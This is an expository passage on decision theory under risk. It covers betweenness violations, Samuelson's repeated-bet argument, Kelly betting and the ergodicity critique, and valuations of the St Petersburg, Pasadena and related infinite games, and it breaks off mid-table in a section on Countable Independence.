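Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability*, report widespread violations in experiments of betweenness, the principle that a probability mixture of two gambles should rank between them in preference. They rule out intransitive preferences as the cause. The violations are less systematic when the experimenter presents the mixture in two stages, as a chance of getting one gamble or the other, than when the experimenter presents it as a single gamble with the probabilities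 multiplied out.

This finding matters for Williamson and Bottomley's argument because the case for betweenness is easiest to see in the two-stage form. Some of the violations may come from people who do not recognize a mixture. The finding also counts against the assumption, shared by nearly all these theories, that only final probabilities matter.

Camerer and Ho also fitted three theories to data from nine studies: Gul's, one that weights each probability separately, and one that weights cumulative probabilities. Each adds one parameter to expected utility theory and fits the data much better. Gul's theory does so even though people violate an axiom that it shares with expected utility theory.

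### Reasons or feelings?

Bell treated regret as part of what a person gets, so money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome, and someone who gives up money to avoid regret may be making a sensible trade. On this view, which again uses the redescription strategy, the cycle involves no inconsistency, because $10 after passing up $20 is a different outcome from $10 after passing up $30. The view also implies that people who will never learn what the other option would have paid have less reason to choose as regret theory predicts.

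But if regret and disappointment are feelings, they would often have to be extraordinarily strong to explain people's choices. Even if $5 million has only 1.3 times the utility of $1 million, Gul's agent makes the Allais choices only if its disappointment at drawing the losing ticket in 1B is about twice as bad as getting a million dollars is good, which is as strong as the regret that redescription required. Some people might feel that way, but it is hard to believe that everyone who makes the Allais choices does.

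The alternative is that these comparisons are reasons in themselves, even for someone who feels nothing. This is difficult to defend for regret. A person who pays a dollar to keep A rather than accept B ends up with a dominated gamble, and if they would not have felt any regret, the dollar has bought them nothing. Disappointment aversion is easier to defend because Gul's agent never prefers a dominated gamble. The agent can give extra weight to results below the gamble's value as a strategy, much as Buchak's agent does with results near the bottom of the ranking. But then disappointment is only a name for the weighting, and the agent needs a further argument for using the gamble's own value as the threshold.

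## Does facing many bets change how one should choose?

Someone who turns down one favourable bet may still want a hundred of them. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how the bets combine. They can be additive, where the bettor wins or loses a fixed sum each time regardless of earlier results, or multiplicative, where the bettor wins or loses a share of current wealth and so has less to bet with after a loss.

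### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. As Samuelson recounts in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), one colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such bets. Together, the 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

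Samuelson replied with a theorem. Suppose an expected utility maximizer would refuse the bet at every level of wealth it could reach before the last toss, here from $9,900 below its present wealth to $19,800 above. Let W₉₉ be its wealth after 99 bets. Whatever W₉₉ turns out to be, one more bet lowers expected utility, so this is also true on average:

E[u(W₁₀₀)] < E[u(W₉₉)]

By the same argument, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet being worse than none. The agent must therefore refuse the whole series.

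Agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) meet the theorem's condition whenever they refuse the bet at their present wealth. For a bet X at wealth w, the change in their expected utility is

E[u(w + X)] − u(w) = e^(−αw) × (1 − E[e^(−αX)])

Wealth appears only in the first factor, which is always positive, so a change in wealth cannot turn a refusal into an acceptance. These agents refuse Samuelson's bet if α is above about 0.0048, and they value n independent bets at exactly n times the value of one. The table compares a CARA agent with α = 0.01 to an agent that follows Buchak's risk-weighted theory, with linear utility and r(p) = p².

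| Number of bets | Expected gain | Value to the CARA agent | Value to Buchak's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$35.54 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | $100 | −$71.09 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | −$106.63 | $9.38 |
| 10 | $500 | −$355.44 | $235.70 |
| 100 | $5,000 | −$3,554 | $4,155 |

Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss. Its owners become safer only if they share the business with more people. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. The CARA agent in the table would value these at $48.87, almost their full expected gain of $50.

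The colleague's stated reason was that he was virtually sure to come out ahead. Samuelson showed that "choose whatever will probably leave you better off" cannot serve as a general rule, because it can produce circular preferences. Let X be a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, and let Z be an independent gamble with a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. X will probably beat doing nothing, and doing nothing will probably beat Z, but Z has a 74% chance of beating X.

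### Who may take the series after refusing one bet?

The theorem does not apply to an agent that refuses the bet only near its present wealth. Suppose utility is linear except for a kink at the agent's present wealth, so that each dollar below it counts 2.25 times as much as a dollar above. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 225 = −12.5, so the agent refuses it. Two bets together are worth +37.5, because the most likely result is one win and one loss, which nets $100.

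Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* cites a more general result that Stephen Ross published in 1999. An expected utility maximizer will accept a long enough series of favourable, independent bets if u(x)e^(ax) approaches zero as x falls without limit, for every positive a. This means its utility must fall more slowly than any exponential function as losses grow. Zhao describes agents who fail this condition as extraordinarily risk-averse, but the condition excludes more agents than that suggests. Any risk-averse agent whose absolute risk aversion never decreases as it gets poorer will fail it, because that agent's utility falls at least exponentially.

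Logarithmic utility also fails. An agent with this utility function accepts one of Samuelson's bets when it has more than $200, but it needs more than $10,000 to commit to 100 of them. This is because logarithmic utility is undefined once wealth reaches zero, so the agent will accept no chance of ruin. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers with decreasing absolute risk aversion*, finds that for utility functions like this one, the wealth an agent needs to accept the bets rises with their number. So an agent with logarithmic utility that has too little wealth to accept one bet will also reject a hundred.

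Agents that do not maximize expected utility can also avoid Samuelson's conclusion. Stefánsson points out in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that the theorem depends on a dominance principle for events, on which an agent that would refuse the 100th bet however the first 99 turned out must prefer 99 bets to 100. Buchak rejects this principle, as her treatment of free information showed. Taking 99 bets does not dominate taking 100 state by state, because 100 bets pay more whenever the 100th toss wins. Buchak's theory therefore lets the colleague refuse one bet but accept 100, which seems to count in its favour.

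### The long run as an objection to risk aversion

Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that this advantage also counts against the theory. People are rarely offered 100 bets at once, but they face small risks all their lives, such as taking an unreliable train or trying a new restaurant. As the number of bets grows, their average value to Buchak's agent approaches their expected utility. An agent that makes one plan for its whole life and sticks to it will therefore treat small risks almost as an expected utility maximizer would, and will accept the single bet that the theory was supposed to justify refusing.

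Buchak's defenders could let agents choose how many decisions to consider together, but then the theory gives little guidance. Suppose the choice between cycling to work and taking the train has the same utilities as Samuelson's bet, and cycling is the safe option. The agent in the table will cycle if it plans two days at a time and take the train if it plans three. Its choices depend so much on how it groups them that its risk function no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

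Thoma's objection applies to any theory that approves of the colleague's choices, but it does not affect the CARA agent, who refuses the bets however they are grouped. The long view still has wide appeal as practical advice. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman urge managers to judge modest risks as parts of a portfolio, and they regard much of managers' caution as an error rather than a preference.

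But considering the whole series of bets may not be enough to change what an agent does. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, imagines that the colleague gets 100 offers in turn and learns each result before the next offer. He would refuse the last offer because by then he faces a single bet. Foreseeing this, he refuses the 99th, and so on back to the first. He would pay someone to commit him to all 100, but without that commitment he ends up with none. Stefánsson compares his successive selves to herders who ruin a common pasture, each acting reasonably given what the others will do.

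A resolute agent avoids this problem by keeping to its plan. Stefánsson denies that this is rational, since a person can choose only for the present and should not act against what they prefer at the time. However, the backward reasoning works only if the agent knows which bet is last and each bet is settled promptly. Thoma notes that it fails if, after every bet, another remains likely enough. If all the results arrive at the end, the last offer adds one bet to 99 unsettled ones, and Buchak's agent will want it. Decisions about careers and savings are often more like this than like a series of coin tosses with immediate payment.

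### Where risk aversion survives

Zhao extends the long-run argument to moral choices. A rescuer can save four of ten trapped hikers for certain, or take a 50% chance of saving all ten. Many people would save the four. Over 100 such rescues, however, always taking the chance has only about a 1.8% probability of saving fewer people than always saving the four. Zhao concludes that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected moral value each time, even when the exact decision will never recur, because each decision belongs to a long series of risky ones.

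Wilkinson argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that even a long series of bets is often too short to change what a risk-averse agent should choose. In one example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, taking the gamble every time becomes better than choosing the certain cure every time only after about 2,540 repetitions. If it is the logarithm of one plus the number cured, this takes about 5,060 repetitions. For Buchak's agent with r(p) = p², it takes more than 320,000. Wilkinson's own figure for this agent is 11, which is far too low, because the agent values 11 of the gambles at about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 cures for certain.

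In other cases, repetition never makes a risk-averse agent agree with a risk-neutral one. If two options have equal expected value, the risk-averse agent still prefers the safer one. Agents with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) do not change their ranking. And however many small decisions an agent still faces, they hardly affect a decision with high enough stakes. For example, a head of government deciding whether to start a war cannot rely on later decisions to even out the result.

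In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022), Wilkinson gives an argument for risk neutrality that applies even to a single choice. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should consider what its choice indicates about the world, including what similar agents elsewhere will do. If there are enough such agents, taking a moral gamble once is like taking it many times. The argument assumes that far-off effects matter morally, and that more agents tend to make the same choice as this one than the opposite choice.

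All these arguments depend on the results of the bets being independent, which they might not be when many AI systems make the same choice. If a single coin toss settled all 100 of Samuelson's bets, his colleague would have an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000.

### Bets that multiply

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of their wealth a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. Suppose the gambler stakes a share f on an even-money bet that wins with probability p. Each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. By the law of large numbers, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per round approaches

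g(f) = p × log(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. If the bet wins 60% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 20% of current wealth. For a bet that pays b dollars per dollar staked, the formula is f = p − (1 − p)/b. Samuelson's bet pays two to one on a fair coin, so its Kelly fraction is 25%, which is $100 for someone with $400.

Staking more than the Kelly fraction raises average wealth but makes the typical gambler poorer, as the 60% bet shows for someone who starts with $100:

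| Share staked | Growth of average wealth per round | Log growth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.015 | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.020 | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | $78 |
| 100% | 20% | falls without limit | $0 |

Average and typical results can differ greatly. Suppose a coin flip either raises a person's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so wealth on a typical path shrinks by about 5% per round. In a simulation in Collins's *ergodicity economics a primer*, everyone started with $100, and after 100 rounds the mean was $16,697 and the median was 52 cents. About 86% of the people had lost money, while the richest held 70% of all the wealth. The bet can still be good for someone who doesn't have to stake everything, since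 staking a quarter of one's wealth each round gives positive expected log growth of about 0.006.

### The ergodicity critique

The physicist Ole Peters considers this gap a basic problem for economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across many people at one moment. Wealth is not ergodic when bets multiply it. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters argues that an expected value averages over many possible lives, though a person lives only one, and that a person should instead maximize how fast their wealth grows over time. This means maximizing expected dollars when bets add to or subtract from wealth, and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply it. How wealth changes would then explain what economists interpret as a taste for safety, without a utility function.

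Samuelson had criticized a similar argument for Kelly's rule in the 1970s. Over a long enough series, the rule almost certainly leaves a gambler richer than staking any other fixed share. But this is the colleague's reasoning again, and it leaves out how much better or worse the unlikely results are. Maximizing expected log growth is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, and not everyone has that function. On the 60% bet, an agent with utility √x should stake about 38% of its wealth, and one with utility −1/x about 10%. Neither has any reason to move towards Kelly's 20% as the number of rounds grows.

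In 2020, Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to Peters that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. The theory can evaluate the whole distribution of wealth after 100 rounds, including the 86% of cases that end in a loss. Peters's rule also favours strange choices when bets add or subtract fixed sums, such as repeatedly risking $900 to win $901, even for someone with only $1,000. Maximizing growth suits people whose preferences fit logarithmic utility, but the growth argument does not show that everyone should have those preferences.

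### Betting experiments

In an experiment that Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey reported in 2016, 61 students and young finance professionals bet on a simulated coin that they knew had a 60% chance of landing heads. Each started with $25, had 30 minutes to bet, and could win at most $250. A typical Kelly bettor would reach that limit in about 115 tosses, but only 21% of the participants reached it, and 28% went bust. The average payout was $91. Eighteen people staked everything on a single toss, and about two-thirds bet on tails at some point. Even people with financial training do not seem to find the growth-maximizing strategy unaided.

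In a Copenhagen study published in 2021, David Meder and colleagues tested Peters's theory more directly. Their 18 participants gambled on two days. On one day, outcomes added fixed sums to their wealth in the game or subtracted them, and on the other, outcomes multiplied that wealth. Participants were more risk-averse when outcomes multiplied their wealth, and their choices came close to those that maximize growth. A single fixed utility function does not easily explain the change. But the sample was small and participants spent each session learning how that day's outcomes worked, so the experiment cannot establish whether people adapt in this way outside the laboratory.

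## What is a gamble worth when its expected value is infinite or undefined?

So far, every gamble has had a finite expected value. Other gambles have an infinite expected value or none at all, even though every amount they can pay is finite. The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and in general 2ⁿ dollars on toss n. The chance that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so every term in the expected value adds exactly $1:

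(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + (1/8) × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. Someone who maximizes expected dollars should therefore give up everything they own to play once, although they have only a one in four chance of winning more than $4.

### Cramér, Bernoulli and the limited bank

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, wrote in 1713. His version used a die, which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced with a coin in 1728, setting the prizes at 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on.

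Cramér offered two solutions, both of which value money by the use a person can make of it. The first assumes that a sensible person gets no more use out of 20 million coins than out of 10 million. If every prize above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) is worth only as much as 2²⁴ coins, the first 24 terms add half a coin each and the later terms add one coin in total, so the game is worth 13 coins. The second assumes that the value of money is proportional to the square root of the amount, which makes the game worth as much as a sure 2.9 coins.

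Daniel Bernoulli reached a similar answer independently and published it in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. He used the logarithm instead of the square root. If utility is the logarithm of the winnings alone, the dollar version of the game has an expected utility of

(1/2) log 2 + (1/4) log 4 + (1/8) log 8 + … = (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) × log 2 = 2 log 2 = log 4

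and so a certainty equivalent of $4. Bernoulli himself applied the logarithm to total wealth, so the game is worth more to richer people. Its certainty equivalent is about $11 for someone who has $1,000 and about $21 for someone who has $1 million.

Another objection is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey concluded that anyone who offers the unlimited game is lying. Suppose the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, and hands over all of it if the first head comes after toss 40. The first 40 terms add $1 each. The chance of getting past toss 40 is 1/2⁴⁰, so the remaining cases add 2⁴⁰/2⁴⁰ = $1, and the game is worth $41. Doubling the bank's money would raise the game's value by only $1.

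But the expected value can be infinite even if the player doubts that the bank will pay. Goodsell (2023) points out in *Unbounded Utility* that the chance of being paid can fall towards zero as the debt grows, so long as it falls slowly enough. If the bank honours a debt of 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/n, the expected value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which also grows without limit. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as extra years of happy life, which no bank has to hold in advance.

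### Menger's game

Bernoulli's solution works only because the logarithm grows much more slowly than the prizes. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger noted that the problem returns if the prizes grow faster. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility and the prize on toss n is e^(2ⁿ) dollars. The first four prizes are $7.39, $54.60, $2,981 and about $8.9 million. Their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each term again adds 1 to the expected utility.

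For any utility function with no upper bound, the same construction produces a game with infinite expected utility. For each n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and the game pays that prize with probability 1/2ⁿ. Only utility functions that are bounded above, such as 1 − e^(−αx) or −1/x, avoid this problem.

Theories that weight probabilities don't avoid infinite values either. For Buchak's agent with linear utility and r(p) = p², the dollar game is worth 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $3. But if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, the value is 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + …, which is infinite. Cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 estimates gives an infinite value even with the original prizes, because it overweights small probabilities. Each further step up in the prize eventually adds about 20% more to the total than the step before.

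Philosophers therefore usually state the prizes in units of utility. The dollars in the games below can stand for such units, as if each additional dollar mattered equally to the player.

Some accept that the St Petersburg game is then worth any finite price. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, consider versions that the bank calls off if no head has come by toss 10, toss 11 and so on. These are worth $10, $11 and so on, and the full game is better than all of them. However, expected value is too coarse a measure to guide choices between games when it is infinite for each of them. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays $1 more than the St Petersburg game whatever the coin does. It is plainly better, but its expected value is infinite too, so expected utility theory ranks the two as equal.

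### The Pasadena and Altadena games

In 2004 the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a game with no expected value, finite or infinite. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The Altadena game pays $1 more in every case.

| First head on toss | Probability | Pasadena | Probability × payment | Altadena |
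|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2.00 | 1 | $3.00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2.00 | −1/2 | −$1.00 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2.67 | 1/3 | $3.67 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4.00 | −1/4 | −$3.00 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $6.40 | 1/5 | $7.40 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −$10.67 | −1/6 | −$9.67 |

Added from the top down, the terms for the Pasadena game approach the natural logarithm of 2:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Now take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

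1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, and each term is half the corresponding term in the first series, so the total is about 0.35. With two gains before each loss, the total is about 1.04.

The terms can be ordered to give any total. To get 2, we add gains until the total passes 2, which takes eight terms (1 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 2.02). We then subtract the first loss, leaving 1.52, add more gains until the total passes 2 again, subtract the next loss, and so on. The gains and the losses each have an infinite sum, so there are always enough left to bring the total back to 2 from either side. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 2. In general, the order affects the total exactly when the gains and the losses both have infinite sums (Vallentyne and Lauwers 2014, *Decision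 theory without finite standard expected value*).

The order in which someone lists the payments should not affect the game's price, even though the order of the tosses might seem the natural one. Nover and Hájek imagine that the bank has written each payment on its own card, with the toss it belongs to. If the bank drops the cards and stacks them in another order, they still describe the same game.

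The Altadena game makes the gap in the theory more serious. It leaves the player $1 better off than the Pasadena game no matter which toss gives the first head, but neither game has an expected value, so we cannot rank them by expected value.

### Comparing payments one by one

Colyvan's solution, published in 2008, is to compare the two gambles' payments in each state before adding anything up. The relative expectation of A over B is

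p₁ × [u(a₁) − u(b₁)] + p₂ × [u(a₂) − u(b₂)] + …

and A is better if this is above zero. Altadena pays $1 more than Pasadena in every state, so its relative expectation is $1. The same goes for Petrograd over St Petersburg. The rule also tolerates exceptions. If Petrograd paid $1 less than St Petersburg when the first head came on toss 100, it would no longer be better in every state, but its relative expectation would still be almost exactly $1.

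The rule does not put a price on the Pasadena game, because subtracting a sure sum from every payment leaves a series whose total still depends on the order. It can also fail to rank two games when one is clearly better. In the encyclopedia's entry, Martin Peterson describes two games that both pay the St Petersburg prizes plus a free turn at another St Petersburg game as a bonus. The first game gives the bonus if the first head comes on toss 2, and the second gives it if the first head comes on toss 3. The first is better because the player is twice as likely to get the bonus. But it has an infinite advantage if the first head comes on toss 2 and an infinite disadvantage if it comes on toss 3, so the relative expectation is undefined.

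The rule also has trouble because it compares the games' results state by state. If separate coins settle Altadena and Pasadena, either game may pay far more than the other, and the expected advantages and disadvantages are both infinite, so the rule can't rank the games. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* avoids this by first arranging each gamble's results from worst to best. It then compares the worst hundredth of Altadena's results with the worst hundredth of Pasadena's, and so on up, and Altadena pays $1 more at every step.

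Meacham's rule respects stochastic dominance. It also ranks the Moscow game, another of Peterson's examples, above the St Petersburg game. Moscow pays the same prizes but uses a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. Long runs of tails are therefore more likely, so when each game's results are arranged from worst to best, Moscow pays at least as much as St Petersburg at every point. But rearranging the results does not by itself give the Pasadena game a value, because the game's expected gain above any sure sum and its expected shortfall below that sum are both infinite. Goodsell counts Meacham among the theorists who accept that some gambles cannot be ranked.

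### Averages over many plays

In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran looked for a price for the Pasadena game by considering what happens when someone plays it many times. For an ordinary gamble, the law of large numbers links the average result to the expected value in two ways. Under the strong law, the average settles down at the expected value with probability 1 as play continues. Under the weak law, if the number of plays is fixed in advance, the chance that the average is within any chosen distance of the expected value, such as one cent, approaches 1 as that number grows.

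Easwaran proved that the average payoff over repeated plays of the Pasadena game will sooner or later rise above any given amount and fall below any given amount. A player who may stop at any time can therefore almost certainly make as much profit as they want, whatever the price per play. But if the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average is very likely to be close to ln 2. Easwaran calls this the game's weak expectation and tentatively proposes it as the value of a single play. The weak expectation of the Altadena game is 1 + ln 2, or about $1.69, so the rule gives both games a value and correctly ranks Altadena higher.

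Vallentyne and Lauwers set out two conditions for a gamble to have a finite weak expectation. First, extreme results must be rare enough that the chance of winning or losing more than x, multiplied by x, shrinks to zero as x grows. In the Pasadena game, the chance of a result larger than 2ⁿ/n is 1/2ⁿ, so the product is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. Second, the expected value calculated without wins and losses larger than x must approach a fixed number as x grows. This amounts to adding the terms in order from the smallest payment to the largest. In the Pasadena game that is also the order of the tosses, so the total is ln 2, and dropping the cards makes no difference.

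The average approaches ln 2 extremely slowly. In a million plays, there is a 6% chance that at least one wins or loses more than $1 million, which alone would move the average by more than $1. In a trillion plays, the chance that a single result moves the average that far is still about 3%.

Sprenger and Heesen object, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, that Easwaran's rule has force only for someone willing to neglect results that are improbable enough, and that such a person could just as well neglect different improbable results. The Pasadena game becomes infinitely good if we ignore the losses after toss 20, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 3 million, and infinitely bad if we instead ignore the gains after toss 20. Easwaran's rule treats large gains and large losses alike, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes the point at issue, because nothing in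 the game makes this the right way to neglect results.

Sprenger and Heesen find a role for weak expectations if utility is bounded. People with different bounded utility functions may disagree about the price of one Pasadena game, but Sprenger and Heesen prove that the prices they would pay for the average of n games all approach ln 2 as n grows. This supports ln 2 as a price only for the long run. Easwaran's step from many plays to one resembles the reasoning of Samuelson's colleague in reverse and is open to the same doubt, because someone who plays once gets a single result, not an average. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

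Some games have no finite weak expectation. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning more than 2ⁿ dollars is 1/2ⁿ, so the product in the first condition stays at 1. Paul Bartha's Arroyo game also fails this condition. It pays $2 with probability 1/2, −$3 with probability 1/6, $4 with probability 1/12, and so on. The nth outcome has probability 1/(n(n + 1)) and is a gain of n + 1 dollars when n is odd and a loss of n + 1 dollars when n is even. The terms of its expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in the Pasadena game, but large results are more likely.

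Vallentyne and Lauwers extend Easwaran's rule to give infinite values to games in which the average grows without limit. One such game has the losses of the Pasadena game but gains of $4, $64, $1,024 and so on, the squares of the St Petersburg prizes. It has no standard expected value, because its expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, but the gains are so much larger that the average is certain to pass any level and stay above it. Vallentyne and Lauwers also combine the rule with Colyvan's, so that it can measure the difference between two gambles as well as the value of one. The combined rule ranks Petrograd above St Petersburg, and Altadena above Pasadena even when each game uses its own coin.

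Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that their theory leaves some pairs of gambles unranked. A more serious drawback is that, as Goodsell notes, they reject the principle that two gambles are equally good if they offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Goodsell calls this a drastic step. Without that principle, a St Petersburg game played with one coin need not be as good as the same game played with another.

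### Adding axioms instead of formulas

All these rules begin with a way of adding up numbers, and it is hard to show that any one way is right. Hájek and Nover suggested in 2006 that further axioms about preference might settle the value of the Pasadena game.

Bartha's theory keeps the standard axioms except Continuity. It measures a gamble A against another gamble B and a base point Z that is no better than either:

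relative utility = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)]

If A, B and Z are worth $10, $20 and $0, the utility of A relative to B, with Z as the zero point, is 0.5. For infinite games, the number comes from the agent's preferences. Suppose Petrograd+ always pays $2 more than the St Petersburg game, and the agent finds Petrograd exactly as good as a coin flip between the two. Then Petrograd is halfway between them in value. But the measure can miss some of the agent's preferences. Relative to the St Petersburg game, a sure $1 and a sure $2 both have a utility of 0, although the agent prefers $2. Because the theory starts from the agent's preferences, it also offers limited help to someone who has no idea how good the Pasadena game is.

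Goodsell's "Decision Theory Unbound" keeps more of the standard theory. Its axioms require preferences to be complete and transitive and to satisfy Independence and stochastic dominance, and they allow utility to be unbounded above and below. Preferences that satisfy these axioms therefore rank Altadena above Pasadena, Petrograd above St Petersburg, and St Petersburg above every guaranteed sum. The axioms do not include Countable Independence, which extends Independence to infinitely many cases.

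Goodsell proves that the axioms are consistent, even though there are many of them and utility has no limit. Part of the proof uses a test that caps gains and losses at an amount t, so that any larger gain counts as a gain of t and any larger loss as a loss of t. Each gamble then has a finite expected value. A counts as at least as good as B if its capped expected value is at least as high for every cap beyond some point. In Peterson's example, the game with the likelier bonus ranks higher because its lead keeps growing as the cap rises. The test satisfies every axiom except Completeness, which fails because for some pairs the gamble with the higher capped value keeps changing as the cap rises. Goodsell then proves that some complete ranking agrees with the test, but the proof does not show how to construct one.

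Goodsell's axioms guarantee that agents follow expected utility when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, but not when it has infinitely many. For example, a gamble that pays n dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected value of exactly $2. Under any cap it is worth slightly less than $2, so the test ranks it below a sure $2.

To say more about particular games, Goodsell adds two symmetry principles. Adding the same amount to every payment in two gambles, or multiplying every payment by the same positive number, should not change which gamble is better. Changing the sign of every payment should reverse the ranking.

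These principles give an exact value to the alternating St Petersburg game, in which the player loses $2 if the first head comes on toss 1, wins $4 if it comes on toss 2, loses $8 if it comes on toss 3 and so on. The game's expected value is undefined, because the partial sums of −1 + 1 − 1 + … alternate between −1 and 0 forever. Call the game P, and suppose it is better than a sure loss of 50 cents. Multiplying all the payments by −2 reverses the ranking, so the game −2P is worse than a sure gain of $1. But P is equivalent to a coin flip between losing $2 and playing −2P, because a tail on the first toss restarts the game with every payment multiplied by −2. By Independence, P is therefore worse than a coin flip between losing $2 and gaining $1, which is worth −50 cents, and this contradicts the supposition. Supposing that P is worse than a sure loss of 50 cents leads to a contradiction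 in the same way, so in a complete ranking P must be exactly as good as that loss.

Goodsell adds one more axiom, which makes preferences continuous in a certain sense, and proves that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2, as Easwaran proposed, and that Arroyo is too. The argument for Arroyo starts by adding 50 cents to every payment. The outcomes become $2.50, −$2.50, $4.50, −$4.50 and so on, with each loss less likely than the gain of the same size. The player has a 1/2 chance of gaining $2.50 and a 1/6 chance of losing it. By symmetry, a 1/6 chance of the gain cancels the loss, which leaves a 1/3 chance of gaining $2.50. After all such cancellations, the remaining gains have an ordinary expected value of 0.5 + ln 2, so the original game, without the added 50 cents, is worth ln 2.

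This argument for ln 2 is better than those based on the order of the tosses or the average of many plays, because it does not depend on neglecting anything. But it requires accepting the symmetry principles for gambles without an expected value. Goodsell shows that the other axioms do not imply these principles, so a person can consistently accept those axioms while rejecting the principles and the prices that follow from them.

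### How the problem spreads

Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson argued in 2012 that the problem affects even people who never expect to be offered such a game. Suppose you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and you think there is some tiny chance that the choice will lead to a Pasadena game. Multiplying the game's gains and losses by a tiny probability leaves both sums infinite, so neither meal has an expected value. Colyvan had earlier suggested accepting that the Pasadena game has no expected value. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rule of maximizing expected utility would apply to almost no decisions.

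The newer rules solve part of the problem. If both meals carry the same chance of the same Pasadena game, settled by the same coin, Colyvan's rule cancels the game out and leaves only the food to compare. If the chances differ, they don't fully cancel, and his rule gives no answer. Easwaran's rule does, because under it a one-in-a-trillion chance of the Pasadena game adds only about 0.69 trillionths of a dollar to the value of a meal.

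It is harder to keep St Petersburg games from deciding ordinary choices. Suppose you think you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing a St Petersburg game if you order pizza, and a two-in-a-trillion chance if you order Chinese food. Goodsell's axioms then require you to order the Chinese food, however much you dislike it, because the extra one-in-a-trillion chance outweighs any finite difference between the meals. To avoid this while keeping the axioms for ordinary gambles, you would have to put a limit on utility or, as the naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777, ignore very small probabilities.

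## Can preferences without an upper limit of value be consistent?

Goodsell's axioms allow utility to grow without limit, but only because they leave out Countable Independence. Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that an agent that violates Countable Independence faces the same kinds of problems as one that violates Independence itself.

### Swapping a result for a fresh gamble

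Suppose an agent values every dollar equally, without limit, and owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game. The agent prefers this ticket to any finite sum of money, although the ticket can only pay a finite sum. Someone offers to tell the agent what A will pay, and then to swap that payment for ticket B, for a second St Petersburg game with its own coin. The swap costs $100.

If the first head comes on toss 4, A pays $16. The agent still prefers ticket B less $100 to any finite sum, so it swaps. It would also swap if A paid $16 million, so it knows in advance that it will end up with B less $100 whatever A pays. But A originally offered the same chances as B without the fee, so the agent ends up with something worse than what it first held. B may pay more than A, but the agent would have refused the exchange before learning what A paid.

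A more foresighted agent gets into a different kind of trouble. Suppose it will hear the news unless it pays $50 to avoid it.

| Plan | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|
| Pay to avoid the news | A − $50 |
| Listen, then keep A's payment | A |
| Listen, then swap | B − $100 |

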